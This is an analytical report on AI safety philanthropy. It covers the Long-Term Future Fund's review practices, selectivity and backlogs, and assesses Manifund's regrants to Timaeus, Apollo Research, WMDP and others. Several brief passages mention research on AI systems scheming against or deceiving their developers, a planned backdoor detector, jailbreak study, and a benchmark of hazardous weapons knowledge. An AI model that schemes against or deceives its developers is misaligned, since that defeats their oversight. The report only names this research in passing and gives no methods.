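Funders can add review only where a project looks dangerous. Before the LTFF gave $17,000 to someone studying the security of new biotechnology, Zhang asked an academic in the field for frank feedback, then checked that person's reasoning with a biosecurity researcher outside academia. He still felt he had to defer to them more than he would have liked. Two outside opinions are a lot for a grant that small, but the work's potential for harm had little to do with the grant's size.

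Harmful projects are also a particular problem when many people can each make grants alone. Suppose each of five regrantors has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one. If they judge independently, there is a 41% chance that at least one will fund it. Good but unusual projects are also more likely to be funded when they need only one supporter, so a rule that prevents the harmful grants will block some of the best ones too.

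### How selective was the LTFF?

A fund with light review can still turn down most applicants. The LTFF paid 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues. It accepted 37.4% of applications, or 50% excluding desk rejections, which are applications that a fund turns down without a full evaluation. *Long-Term Future Fund December 2021 grant recommendations*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, puts the rate without desk rejections at 54% for late 2021.

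| Period | All applications | Without desk rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | No figure | 54% |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 37.4% | 50% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 19.3% | 23.7% |

By 2024, the LTFF was about as selective as NSF was in 2025. It had raised its standard at the end of 2022 because there was less money for its kind of work, and raised it several more times in 2023 as its own cash ran low. By its mid-2023 standard, it would have turned down 28% of the grants it made earlier in 2022. More careful review had little to do with this increase in selectivity. Acceptance rates also depend on who applies, and an open call with a short form attracts many people who have little chance.

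Most managers worked 3 to 10 hours a week on the fund. By 2023, one manager typically evaluated each application and the chair, Asya Bergal, gave a second opinion. One manager guessed that he and his colleagues explicitly calculated the costs and benefits of 5–20% of grants. Another usually compared each application with a grant that was only just worth making. If a project cost three times as much as that grant, he asked whether it would do more good than three such grants.

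They also put a lot of weight on the person. Oliver Habryka recommended $220,000 for a year of research by Alexander Turner, although he disagreed quite strongly with the direction of Turner's work. Turner had produced more insight than Habryka expected from an approach he thought would fail, and Habryka wanted to reward research that proved him partly wrong. Habryka also recommended $100,000 over two years for the theorist Vanessa Kosoy. He had engaged relatively little with her main research, which is very technical, and had found nobody who could explain it to him simply. He relied on good references and on the understanding she showed in other discussions.

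A specialist panel could have judged Kosoy's mathematics better than Habryka. It might also have marked Turner down for the research direction, which Habryka deliberately overlooked. Whether this makes light review better or worse depends on how well an evaluator can judge people whose work he doesn't believe in or can't follow.

The hardest choices are among projects that all look respectable. The Long-Term Future Fund once published nine fictionalised applications based on grants that it had narrowly accepted or rejected. They would have cost $566,000 in total, and included:

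- $6,000 for somebody with a full-time job to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable programs
- $25,000 for an expert in international law to finish a book on AI governance
- $50,000 for a year of building an AI safety community in Southeast Asia
- $60,000 for six months of independent research on whether AI systems could deceive their developers
- $175,000 for three years of a PhD on predicting how AI systems behave.

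The fund didn't reveal which proposals it had accepted, and a reader complained about this. But none of the proposals is an obvious waste of money, and most of the applicants have publications or a record of running projects. NIH's reviewers also disagree about proposals of this kind. A longer review might have ranked them differently, but it is hard to be confident that the ranking would have been better.

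### Friends, pitches and private grants

Even an evaluator with good judgement can be hard to hold to account. One former LTFF manager decided not to return partly because the fund moved money mainly within existing social circles, with relatively little supervision. The manager thought the fund had recruited from too narrow a pool and should hire people with more time, even if they had less expertise. Grantees also sometimes become grantmakers. Joel Becker and Gavin Leech received LTFF grants of $27,248 and $5,625 in 2022, and both later chose grants, Becker for Manifund and Leech for grantmaking.ai.

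The usual reply is that knowing somebody is a kind of evidence. An anonymous evaluator on Lightcone Commons prefers to fund people after seeing them do good work, because that gives more time to judge their skill and character than an application does. This evaluator is happy to fund friends and former collaborators, but not partners or plausible romantic interests. The argument has some merit, but friends also have reasons to overrate each other. The harm from relying on friends is also hard to see, because nobody records which strangers would have done better with the money.

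Conflicts can involve organisations too. Bergal chaired the LTFF while working for Open Philanthropy, which provided about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022. She stressed that a decision by one should not be taken to predict a decision by the other. Still, an applicant rejected by Open Philanthropy could reasonably wonder how independent the LTFF's decision would be. The LTFF began to distance itself from Open Philanthropy in August 2023, partly to get a wider range of views.

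When one person evaluates a grant, the decision also depends on that person's experience. Zhang's first substantial investigation for the LTFF led to a $200,000 grant that he felt "shaky" about at the time. Bergal thought the fund had changed from a "lively epistemic forum" into a "solitary grantmaking machine" as it received more applications. Managers who rarely discuss grants have fewer chances to notice each other's mistakes.

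Applicants have an incentive to make their projects sound better than they are, and Habryka thinks this often makes evaluation adversarial. To discourage people who mainly wanted money, the LTFF often offered about 70% of what they could earn in industry. Zhang has warned of adverse selection, where a project looks good on paper but other funders have turned it down for reasons that aren't public. The anonymous evaluator disagrees, and thinks many of the best cheap projects go unfunded because large funders prefer prestigious ones. Both probably happen, and a quick phone call to another funder can help show which applies to a given project.

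An organisation with money of its own can mislead a funder without exaggerating anything, by asking it to pay for the organisation's most appealing project and then spending the money saved on something less useful. Caleb Parikh had this worry, among others, about a $72,827 request from the company Conjecture for an AI safety workshop in Japan. He estimated that the grant was only about a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been, but he still made it. A longer review of the workshop plan would not have helped much, because the problem was in the rest of the company's budget.

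Outsiders can't check a grant they don't know about. According to the LTFF's report for 2022–23, 52 grantees had asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants, which totaled $1.41 million, or about 12% of the money. In the following 11 months, 13 grantees who received about $530,000 made the same request, and 25 others, who received about $790,000, asked the fund to leave out their names.

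Bergal ended the requirement for public reports and thought this brought in better applicants. Some grantees have a good reason for privacy, such as research that would be dangerous to publicise, but the managers said these were a small minority. More often, people early in their careers don't want a small grant to link them publicly with effective altruism. Zhang came to like anonymous grants slightly less because he suspected some people asked for privacy just to avoid annoyance. At least one of his colleagues disagreed.

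The LTFF's managers considered letting donors restrict their money to public grants. The restriction would make no difference if only a few donors chose it, because the fund could use everyone else's money for the private grants. But if 10% of grants were private and 80% of donations were restricted, half of the unrestricted money would have to go to private grants, and the donors who gave it might object. A reader of the report suggested a simpler approach, which was to allow privacy for small grants and junior researchers but expect more openness about large grants.

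### Safeguards that don't take months

A second reader is probably the best value. Two hours of somebody's time at $100 an hour costs $200, less than 1% of a $30,000 grant. The second reader should form an opinion before hearing the first one's, since the NIH panels became more united through discussion without getting closer to the other panels. What the fund does when the readers disagree matters just as much. Suppose each reader, judging independently, likes 70% of good projects and 30% of bad ones:

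| Rule | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded |
|---|---|---|
| One reader decides | 70% | 30% |
| Fund if either reader likes it | 91% | 51% |
| Fund only if both like it | 49% | 9% |

A fund looking for a few very successful projects should usually accept a project if either reader likes it, because failures cost little. If a project could do serious harm, the fund should require both readers to approve it.

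Recusal, where an evaluator with a conflict of interest steps aside, takes almost no effort, but it can remove the person who knows the most about the applicant. The evaluator can instead write down what they know and let somebody else decide. Publishing the conflict may be enough for a grant as small as Becker's $7,200 to his former housemate, but it would not be enough for $200,000.

When evaluators publish write-ups, they record their reasons before anyone knows how a project will turn out, and other people can then point out mistakes. But write-ups take time. Bergal dropped the LTFF's regular reports because the managers were overwhelmed with applications. She hoped they would publish some voluntarily, but few did. Evaluators may also leave their strongest doubts out of a document the applicant will read.

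Staged payments reduce the cost of a bad choice without delaying the start. In the invented example, the fund could choose projects after a quick look, pay each one $10,000 immediately and pay the other $20,000 after two months. If it recognised half of the 40 bad projects by then, it would save $400,000, two-thirds of what the long review saved. But if it also stopped two of the nine good projects by mistake, it would lose more than it saved. Staged payments suit equipment and pilot projects better than career changes, because somebody who has to leave a job can't plan around money that might not come.

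Lightcone Commons encourages bigger budgets for grantors whose choices turn out well. This is harder to get right, because with so few hits it is hard to tell skill from luck. Manifund's regrantors made about 11 grants each in the 2025 programme. A very good regrantor, with one project in ten becoming a hit, would still have a 31% chance of having no hits after 11 grants, while a regrantor with half that hit rate would have a 43% chance of having at least one.

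## What became of the projects that small grants paid for?

Manifund's regrantors started in 2023, so some of their early projects have had time to grow or fizzle out. In 2026, while raising money for the next group of regrantors, Manifund published a review of its greatest successes. It asked Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to rank its past grants, and chose Claude's top five and its eighth. One entry covers two recipients, so there are seven in all:

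| Recipient | Amount | Date | Regrantors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Bloom | $25,000 | July 2023 | Marcus Abramovitch |
| Neuronpedia | $2,500 | July 2023 | Austin Chen |
| Timaeus | $143,000 | August 2023 | Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch |
| Apollo Research | $335,000 | August to December 2023 | Tristan Hume, Evan Hubinger, Marcus Abramovitch |
| ChinaTalk | $38,000 | September 2023 to August 2024 | Joel Becker, Evan Hubinger |
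| Robert Long | $7,200 | October 2023 | Joel Becker |
| WMDP benchmark | $190,000 | January 2024 | Dan Hendrycks |

The seven recipients are about 3% of the 201 projects that regrantors had backed by mid-2026, but they got about 15% of the money. They received $106,000 on average, compared with about $25,000 for all projects. Apollo and WMDP each received more than $150,000, which is normally the upper limit for a small grant.

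### Three people who were already at work

Robert Long was already an established expert on AI consciousness when Becker paid him to spend less time on press requests and job hunting. He had led a research group on digital minds, had just released a report on AI consciousness, and was writing a paper with Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher. Long's project received $12,020 in six donations, the largest of which was Becker's $7,200.

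Long finished the paper, *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, and later called the grant "absolutely clutch". He wrote that the paper had turned into a small research programme. He didn't say whether he had written the strategy document, the first of the grant's two goals. He had left $2,020 in his Manifund account, which fits Becker's suspicion that Long didn't really need the money.

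A year after the grant, Long founded Eleos AI. According to Manifund, it has raised more than $2 million and carried out the first welfare evaluations that an AI company had officially commissioned, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Five weeks of part-time pay probably helped Long finish the paper sooner, but it is hard to see how it could have determined whether he founded Eleos. Becker's encouragement may have mattered more than his money, because he had thought Long should be considering whether to start a research group as soon as possible.

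Bloom works on mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal parts of neural networks to try to explain how they reach their answers. He was one of two maintainers of TransformerLens, a popular software package for this research. He had been working independently for six months, and the grant paid for about six more. He used it to study a small model that acts in a simple grid world, then how a language model represents the spelling of words, and published a post on each. In a progress report on Manifund, he wrote that the work had gone more slowly than he expected and that he couldn't claim it had "moved the needle" much.

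Bloom then asked his two main funders whether he could switch to sparse autoencoders, a new technique that separates the activity inside a network into many features, which people can often recognise as concepts. They agreed, and he wrote his own software for training them. Manifund celebrates this later work. He released the SAE Lens library, worked with Google DeepMind on its Gemma Scope project, and now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

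Manifund credits its grant with both SAE Lens and Gemma Scope, but Bloom also had other support. By then Neel Nanda was supervising him through the MATS programme, and Lightspeed Grants had funded him for another six months.

Neuronpedia began as a game in which players explained what individual neurons in a small language model respond to. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, had already built a working version when Chen gave him a retroactive grant of $2,500. Chen estimated that the work would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 on the open market. He admired Lin and the website but was unsure whether the game would be useful for AI safety. Another funder had also just approved $25,000 for Lin.

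Lin turned Neuronpedia from a game into a reference tool for researchers who use sparse autoencoders, and Bloom uploaded his own autoencoders to it. According to Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, Lin had spent all his grants by 9 February 2024 and was paying for the site himself. The LTFF then funded it, and several other funders did so later. Manifund reports that DeepMind and Anthropic now use Neuronpedia's tools.

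Chen considers this one of his most prescient grants. It was a good bet on Lin, but the $2,500 rewarded work already done, so it made a difference only if it encouraged Lin to carry on. Bloom and Lin both succeeded with something other than what their regrantors had first funded, which was research on grid worlds for Bloom and a game about neurons for Lin. A funder who held them to their original plans would have missed those successes.

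### Timaeus

Timaeus started as a six-month project to find out whether developmental interpretability was worth pursuing. Developmental interpretability is the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training, especially at phase transitions, when the network's internal workings change fairly suddenly. The four founders had already published a research agenda and run a conference with about 40 people in person and 140 online. Their Manifund proposal listed no other secured funding, but they had applied to Lightspeed and SFF for a broader version of the project.

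Hubinger, who gave most of the money, had mentored Jesse Hoogland, one of the founders, at MATS. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson calls this the "sweet spot" for regranting, because donors who trust Hubinger's expertise can also benefit from what he knows privately about other people's work. Richardson works for Manifund and wrote this earlier review of its grants in 2025.

Hoogland (2026) reported that the project was a major success. The team completed two promised analyses and wrote papers on them, but it had not yet classified the network's weights at each transition, which was also part of the plan. Some outside support for his view comes from Vanessa Kosoy, the theorist whose own research the LTFF funded. She reviewed the research agenda on the page of *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) and considered it one of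 the most interesting in AI alignment.

Timaeus returned to Manifund in 2024 and asked for $670,000 for four more projects. It raised $80,680, and Hoogland closed the account in August 2026 with an unusually frank report:

- A project on testing how well models understand a subject fed into a later paper, but the team never published the study it had planned, partly because other researchers had taken up some of the key ideas.
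- The team did not build a detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Somebody else completed a similar project.
- Work on whether training favours simple but deceptive solutions produced a position paper, and related research continues.
- The team did not do a project on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards, but it studied related questions elsewhere.

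The results were mixed, and the grant covered about an eighth of the money requested. Other funders, including UK AISI, paid for the rest of Timaeus's work in this period. Manifund's list of successes includes only the first grant.

### Larger grants to organisations

ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, had two part-time staff and a budget of $35,000 a year before its first regrant. That grant, $38,000 paid over about a year, roughly doubled the budget and let the founder, Jordan Schneider, do less paid consulting. Richardson counted 51,000 subscribers in 2025, up from 26,000 at the time of the first grant. He was particularly impressed that ChinaTalk had covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before its models surprised most of the West in January 2025.

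ChinaTalk has since grown to five full-time staff with money from larger funders. Manifund's money probably mattered more here than in some other cases, because it was ChinaTalk's first outside funding. Becker thought philanthropists avoided China partly for political reasons, so there were few other funders to ask. But a larger readership for a newsletter on China and technology is only indirect evidence of progress on AI safety.

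According to Manifund, a PhD student and an undergraduate used the WMDP grant to pay consultants for about 3,600 questions on hazardous knowledge in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers use the questions to test unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model. Manifund calls WMDP the standard benchmark for unlearning.

Apollo Research tests whether AI systems scheme against their developers. It had eight people and about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF when Manifund's regrantors added $335,000, about 14% of the combined total. Manifund reports that Apollo has since grown to around 40 people and tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Manifund admits that this grant is less exciting than some others because Apollo had already raised so much money. Apollo would very likely have existed without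 the regrantors.

### How $143,000 became $7.6 million

Timaeus merged into a new research organisation called Resolution in June 2026. Coefficient Giving then gave Resolution $160 million, its largest AI safety grant to date. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) uses this to put a value on the 2023 grant, as if Timaeus had been a start-up and its donors had been investors:

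1. Timaeus raised $599,700 from all donors in 2023.
2. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of the $160 million, which is $32 million.
3. $32 million is 53 times $599,700.
4. The regrantors' $143,000 multiplied by 53 is $7.6 million.

Manifund points out that this is more than the $5.2 million its regrantors have given away in total. The arithmetic is correct, and it amounts to crediting the regrantors with 24% of the $32 million because they provided about 24% of Timaeus's money in 2023. By the same method, SFF's $455,000, which came a few months later, would be worth about $24 million.

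The 20% is a cautious guess. Four of the seven people Resolution names on its founding team came from Timaeus, but Manifund chose a lower figure because the chief attraction may have been Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at UK AISI, to whom Resolution's research directors report. Coefficient Giving described the grant as support for a new organisation led by Irving.

According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, only $108 million of the grant is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. Counting only the guaranteed money, the multiple falls from 53 to 36, and the regrantors' stake is worth about $5.2 million, which only just pays back the whole programme.

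Manifund also leaves out dilution. When a company raises more money, it issues new shares, and earlier investors own a smaller part of it. Manifund assumes that donors "buy" the same share of Timaeus each year, but doesn't shrink the share of earlier donors. If the donors of 2024, 2025 and 2026 had each received 20% of the organisation, the donors of 2023 would have kept only 51% of their original stake (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), reducing the $7.6 million to $3.9 million. The value would fall below $5.2 million if each year's donors received more than about 12%.

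| Resolution's grant credited to Timaeus | Value using all $160M | Value using the $108M base | Base, with 20% dilution a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $19.1M | $12.9M | $6.6M |
| 20% | $7.6M | $5.2M | $2.6M |
| 10% | $3.8M | $2.6M | $1.3M |

Even the lowest figure in the table is nine times what the regrantors paid. If a later grant is a good measure of value, the Timaeus grant was excellent, but the claim that it pays for the entire programme depends on generous assumptions.

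Without the first Timaeus grant, the estimated value of Manifund's grants drops from $11 million to $3.4 million, against about $5.1 million spent. The only other return Manifund estimates is for Apollo, which it thinks raised about $20 million from investors in 2026 for a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. That is ten times Apollo's first $2 million, so the $335,000 would now be worth about $3.4 million. The remaining $4.7 million or so of grants would have to return at least 36 cents on the dollar for the programme to break even. They may well have done so, but Manifund has not valued them.

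The method can also produce absurd results for very small grants. Long's donors gave $12,020 and Eleos has raised more than $2 million, which is more than 160 times as much and about three times Timaeus's multiple. The multiple is so high mainly because Long received so little.

### Is a later grant a good measure of research?

Research has no market price, so Manifund needs another measure of its value. A later grant is a reasonable one, because Coefficient Giving employs people who know the field and has strong reasons not to waste $160 million. Donors can also check the size of a grant much more easily than they can judge the importance of a paper on phase transitions.

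But the amount depends on how much the funder has to give. Coefficient Giving expects to commit about six times as much to this kind of work in 2026 as it did in 2024. If Resolution's grant were one-sixth as large, it would be about $27 million, and by Manifund's method, the regrantors' stake would be worth $1.3 million, even though Timaeus's research would be just as good.

The amount also depends on what the work costs. Resolution wants to hire 40 to 80 staff within two years, pay them well above what most charities pay, and use a lot of computing power. A mathematician who solved an important problem without hiring anyone would score badly by this measure.

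The grant mainly pays for Resolution's future work. The organisation describes its research as a set of bets, "all of which could fail". Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. It presumably considered the team's past work, but it also liked the leader, the plan and the chance to spend more money quickly. If the research fails, Manifund will have counted $32 million of costs as a benefit in its calculation.

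A start-up's investors can sometimes sell their shares, which gives the price some meaning, but nobody has offered Manifund's regrantors $7.6 million. Manifund has long wanted to create impact markets, where people could buy and sell credit for charitable projects, but it admits in *What happened to impact markets* that its plan to prove the idea with small tests didn't work. The estimate for Apollo at least involves real investors, but they bought part of a company and presumably hope to make money from it.

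### Grants that Manifund thought were a poor fit

In 2025, Richardson also named three grants that he thought were less suitable for regranting. Together they cost $550,000, more than twice as much as the five small grants on the 2026 list.

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, to try out a new benchmark. The proposal was confidential, so other funders could learn little from it. Epoch also had plenty of other funding, and Richardson worried that AI companies could use new benchmarks to train more powerful models.

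Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to AI Frontiers, a new magazine from the Center for AI Safety, which he runs. He was also advising the magazine and became its editor-in-chief. Richardson thought the money was reasonably well spent, but regrantors are meant to find projects elsewhere, since a donor who likes the Center's work can give to it directly.

Hendrycks objected that the magazine had been out for only a couple of weeks. He suggested his grant for WMDP as a better example, because it was similar and had had more time to produce results. That grant is now on Manifund's list of successes, so a project can evidently succeed even when the regrantor is close to it.

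Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French group that works on managing AI risks. Richardson feared that it was growing faster than its fairly inexperienced leaders could handle. Gleave stood by the grant. He thought SaferAI was one of very few groups that had influenced AI policy in the European Union, and it couldn't take money from Open Philanthropy.

Austin Chen, who helps run Manifund, added that these were not necessarily bad grants and some of the recipients deserved a lot more money, but he thought regranting had added little. In most cases one busy regrantor had given a large amount to an organisation that was already well funded. So donors can't tell from the three how often Manifund's grants fail. A list of failures would include people who took the money and produced nothing, and Richardson didn't name any.

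Whether a grant counts as a success also depends on the measure. Manifund judged Timaeus mostly by what came later, but it judged Epoch by whether regranting was needed, and it doesn't claim Aschenbrenner's grant to Epoch as a success. Coefficient Giving has since recommended $68 million for Epoch over three years, so the grant might count as a success by the standard Manifund applied to Timaeus.

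Richardson was pleased with a grant for Gavin Leech's 2024 survey of AI safety research, although the survey got about half as many upvotes on LessWrong as the previous year's edition, and a planned version for policymakers never appeared. Neel Nanda, one of the two regrantors who funded the survey, was less sure that the grant had been a particularly good one.

### An outside look at the LTFF

An outside evaluator can look at all of the grants, including the dull ones. Sempere (2021) did this for two of the LTFF's early rounds in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. Most of the grants came from the second round, which paid $875,150 to 21 recipients (Long-Term Future Fund, *April 2019*, 2019). By then, the recipients had had at least two years to produce something.

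Nuño Sempere, who later became a Manifund regrantor, searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each recipient and compared what he found with what the fund had hoped for. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest. He deliberately kept the searches short and mostly didn't contact the recipients. The other 23 grants came out like this:

| Result | Grants | Money |
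|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations, and they received 41% of the money. Sempere could find little about six other projects, so the true share could be anywhere from 48% to 74%. Those six received more money than any other group. At first he suspected that they had failed, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

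Sempere published two of his assessments as examples. One was of a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated that the grant cost about 7 cents per view, or perhaps 30 cents after allowing for Miles's other income. He rated the grant more successful than expected, but said it was still unclear whether the videos led to more researchers or donors.

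The other was $50,000 for Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Its organiser reported that the money kept it open until 2020, after which it supported itself and moved its events online. Sempere rated this as successful as expected, although he thought the case for its impact was about the same as three years earlier.

These ratings depend heavily on what "expected" means. A hits-based fund expects little from most of its grants, so a project could meet expectations and still not be worth the money. Sempere was a bit disappointed with the results, but thought they might show that the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. He also noticed that people did much better when they had experience with the work they proposed. This would favour applicants like Long and Bloom over people trying to enter the field.

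He kept the other assessments private because a mistaken bad review could hurt the recipient, but he shared them with some of the LTFF's managers, who found them at least somewhat useful. The LTFF changed a lot after 2019, as readers told him at the time, so his results are a better guide to how an outsider can check a fund than to how the LTFF performed in its last years.

### Who gets the credit?

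Most of the successful projects had several funders, and each funder can claim that its own grant was essential. Manifund, the LTFF, SFF and AISTOF all supported Neuronpedia, for example. If each of them counts it as a success, donors will see one success reported four times.

The stories also get simpler as people retell them. Manifund has told potential donors that Leech's survey began with $8,000 from Nanda and that Coefficient Giving then "fund[ed] the rest". In Richardson's more detailed account, $9,000 came from two regrantors, $5,000 from Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) and $12,000 from other donors. Manifund's version leaves out those other donors, who gave almost half of the money.

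Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have found other money without the grant, since SFF gave it $455,000 within months. Hoogland thinks the grant let the team start months earlier, and he is "pretty sure" that having well-known public backers helped persuade SFF and others. If both are right, the regrantors gave Timaeus an earlier start and somewhat better odds of raising more money.

That could still be worth a lot. If Timaeus had only a 2% chance of collapsing without the regrantors, removing that risk was worth $640,000 by Manifund's $32 million estimate. That is more than four times what the regrantors paid, even before counting the months saved. At 10%, it was worth $3.2 million. Nobody knows the right percentage, and Manifund's method doesn't use one. It gives the regrantors 24% of the credit whether Timaeus would have collapsed without them or hardly been affected.

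Asking what would have happened without each funder also has a problem, because the funders' shares of the credit may not add up to 100%. If a project needed money from both A and B, losing either would have stopped it, so each can claim all the credit. If one funder's money would have been enough, the project would have survived losing either, so neither can claim any.

Sempere mentions the Shapley value as a possible solution. Each funder's credit is the average of what it adds across every order in which the funders could have arrived. In both examples, A and B get half the credit each. This stops funders from counting the same success twice, but somebody still has to guess what each combination of funders would have achieved, which is the hard part for Timaeus.

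Manifund warns donors against judging a fund by the famous names it has supported. It argues that the first donation to MATS was worth orders of magnitude more than another donation would be today. Donors could also consider this when judging Manifund's own list, where Apollo received the most money and already had about $2 million.

### A study that would tell donors more

Neither Manifund's reviews nor Sempere's covered what happened to people the funders turned down. If most of those people did just as well without the money, the grantees' successes show that the funders can recognise good people, but not that the grants helped.

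A researcher could use the LTFF's scores to estimate what difference its grants made. Applicants who scored just above the funding line were probably very similar to those who scored just below it, except that they got the money. The researcher could contact both groups two or three years after the decisions and compare them. The fund would not need to run a lottery among borderline applications, because the study would use decisions it has already made.

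The researcher should choose which outcomes to measure before looking at the results. These might include whether each person still works on AI safety, what they have finished and how good it is. Independent experts should judge the work without knowing who received a grant. The researcher should also use the scores managers gave before discussing an application, since a manager who wanted to fund it could have raised its score later to get it past the funding cutoff.

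The rejected applicants would need to say whether they got funding elsewhere. If many did, they might do about as well as the funded applicants. That would mean the LTFF's decision made little difference, which its donors would want to know, even if the funding itself was useful.

Another possible comparison is between people with the same score who applied before and after the LTFF raised its standard. A score high enough for a grant in early 2022 might have been too low a year later. This comparison would include some stronger applications, but AI safety changed quickly in those years, and the later applicants may have had more job offers or faced more competition.

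Finding enough people to study would be hard. If 30% of rejected applicants and 45% of funded ones go on to do something useful, the study would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The LTFF might have enough applicants, as might BlueDot, which has made even more grants. If each follow-up took three hours at $100 an hour, following up all 320 people would cost $96,000, a little more than two average LTFF grants.

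Rare successes are much harder to study. If a grant raises the chance of a major success from 1% to 3%, the study would need about 760 people in each group, and very few funds have that many borderline applicants. Hits-based funders are therefore least likely to detect the effect they care about most. Their biggest hits may also come from applications that scored well above the line, which this comparison excludes.

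It would be better to start with valuable projects and trace their funding. Outside experts could list the 50 most valuable AI safety projects of the past five years without knowing who had funded them. A researcher could then find out who funded each one first, how long it had waited for money and which funders had rejected it. The list would omit projects that failed for lack of money, but it would include the successes that each fund missed, which a fund has little reason to put in its own review.

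## Why do fast funds become slow?

A fund that answers quickly attracts more applicants, and each one takes evaluators' time. Unless the fund adds evaluators just as fast, applicants wait longer. This happened to the LTFF in the early 2020s, and its managers and applicants wrote about it publicly.

### The LTFF's workload

In 2020, the LTFF held three grant rounds. Asya Bergal became chair in February 2021 and replaced the rounds with rolling applications. Within two years, applications had quadrupled and the number of grants had risen almost eightfold.

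| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Money granted | $1.3 million | $9.1 million |
| Applications per week | 4 | 17 |
| Evaluator time for each application | About 6 hours | About 1.5 hours |

The last row assumes that five evaluators each worked five hours a week. The managers generally worked between 3 and 10 hours, which would allow between 55 minutes and three hours per application in the later year. In that time they had to read the application, question the applicant, check references and get a colleague's opinion. At an hour and a half per application, a half-hour call to one reference would take a third of the time.

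Applications also waited a long time for somebody to pick them up. As Caleb Parikh described the process in early 2024, someone assigned an application to a manager, who evaluated it. The other managers then voted, the chair reviewed the evaluation, outside advisers looked at it, and a legal review could follow. If an application goes through all six steps and waits four days at each because the person responsible has another job, it waits 24 days in total, even if the work takes only an hour or two.

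If the work exceeds the available hours, the wait keeps growing. Suppose 17 applications arrive each week and the managers finish 15. After a year, 104 people are waiting, and a new applicant is behind seven weeks of work. If 100 of those waiting each email for news every two weeks, and each reply takes five minutes, the replies take about four hours a week, or a sixth of the managers' 25 hours.

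### What the average hides

The LTFF's median response time was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, while the mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days. A gap this large usually means that a few applicants waited a very long time, though the two figures cover different periods and Bergal warned that the mean was very unstable.

Suppose nine applicants each wait 29 days and a tenth waits 279. The median is 29 days and the mean is 54. On the day they apply, all ten can reasonably expect an answer in a month. On day 30, the tenth applicant knows that something has gone wrong but doesn't know that the answer is still eight months away.

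JJ Hepburn, who ran a small organisation called AI Safety Support, thinks that publishing average decision times can make the wait worse. If the median is 30 days, an applicant on day 35 doesn't know whether a follow-up email would be rude, because the decision isn't officially late. In a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, he compared this to a taxi app that shows the average wait for the past year but not where the driver is.

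He would rather expect an answer in 90 days and get it in 85 than expect it in 30 and get it in 35. This makes sense for someone who has to give notice at work or renew a lease, because they can plan around a known date, but it makes less sense for someone whose job offer expires in two weeks.

### Why the fund didn't keep up

Bergal took much of the blame herself, but she also thought the fund's structure didn't suit its workload. The managers had other jobs and nobody formally managed them, so it was hard to rely on anyone, including her, to work regular hours or keep track of deadlines. Rolling applications made this worse because each one had its own deadline and the work was continuous, whereas with rounds a busy manager could set aside a few weeks in advance.

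She also became a bottleneck, because she assigned applications, tracked deadlines and gave the second opinion on most decisions. Three people joined as permanent managers and left while she was there, mostly to concentrate on their other work. Each replacement added some hours of evaluation but also took up some of her time, since new managers needed far more of her help than experienced ones.

When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, a lot of other money for this work disappeared. More people applied to the LTFF, each decision mattered more because applicants had fewer alternatives, and the aftermath overwhelmed at least one manager.

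The obvious solution was to hire more grantmakers, but people who could judge technical AI safety research generally preferred to do the research themselves. Bergal thought she might have made the problem worse by not being very persuasive, because she wasn't convinced that good researchers should take on grantmaking. Parikh also had trouble hiring, and in 2023 he expected that the chairs of two of his funds would be hard to replace. One reader of *EA Funds organisational update Open Philanthropy matching* suggested giving parts of each evaluation to less experienced people, since one manager seemed to handle each grant from start to finish. This could save specialists some time but would also add another step at which an application can wait.

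The LTFF already had automatic reminders about deadlines, but a reminder doesn't help much if its recipient has many others and little free time. Linchuan Zhang, the fund manager, thought that ignoring one deadline makes it easier to ignore the next, and that this can become part of a fund's culture.

### Applicants' experiences

Hepburn's organisation ran out of money while waiting for the LTFF to decide on his application. A few days after he announced that the organisation was closing, he learned that the decision had been delayed because the LTFF was itself short of money. The LTFF would already have rejected his application if it had been below the fund's usual standard.

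The silence may also have lost him another donor. A few weeks earlier, he had talked to somebody who could have paid for a year of the organisation's work. This person hesitated mainly because the LTFF hadn't decided, and assumed it must have concerns about the project. An email explaining the real problem might have reassured the donor, and would have taken much less time than a decision.

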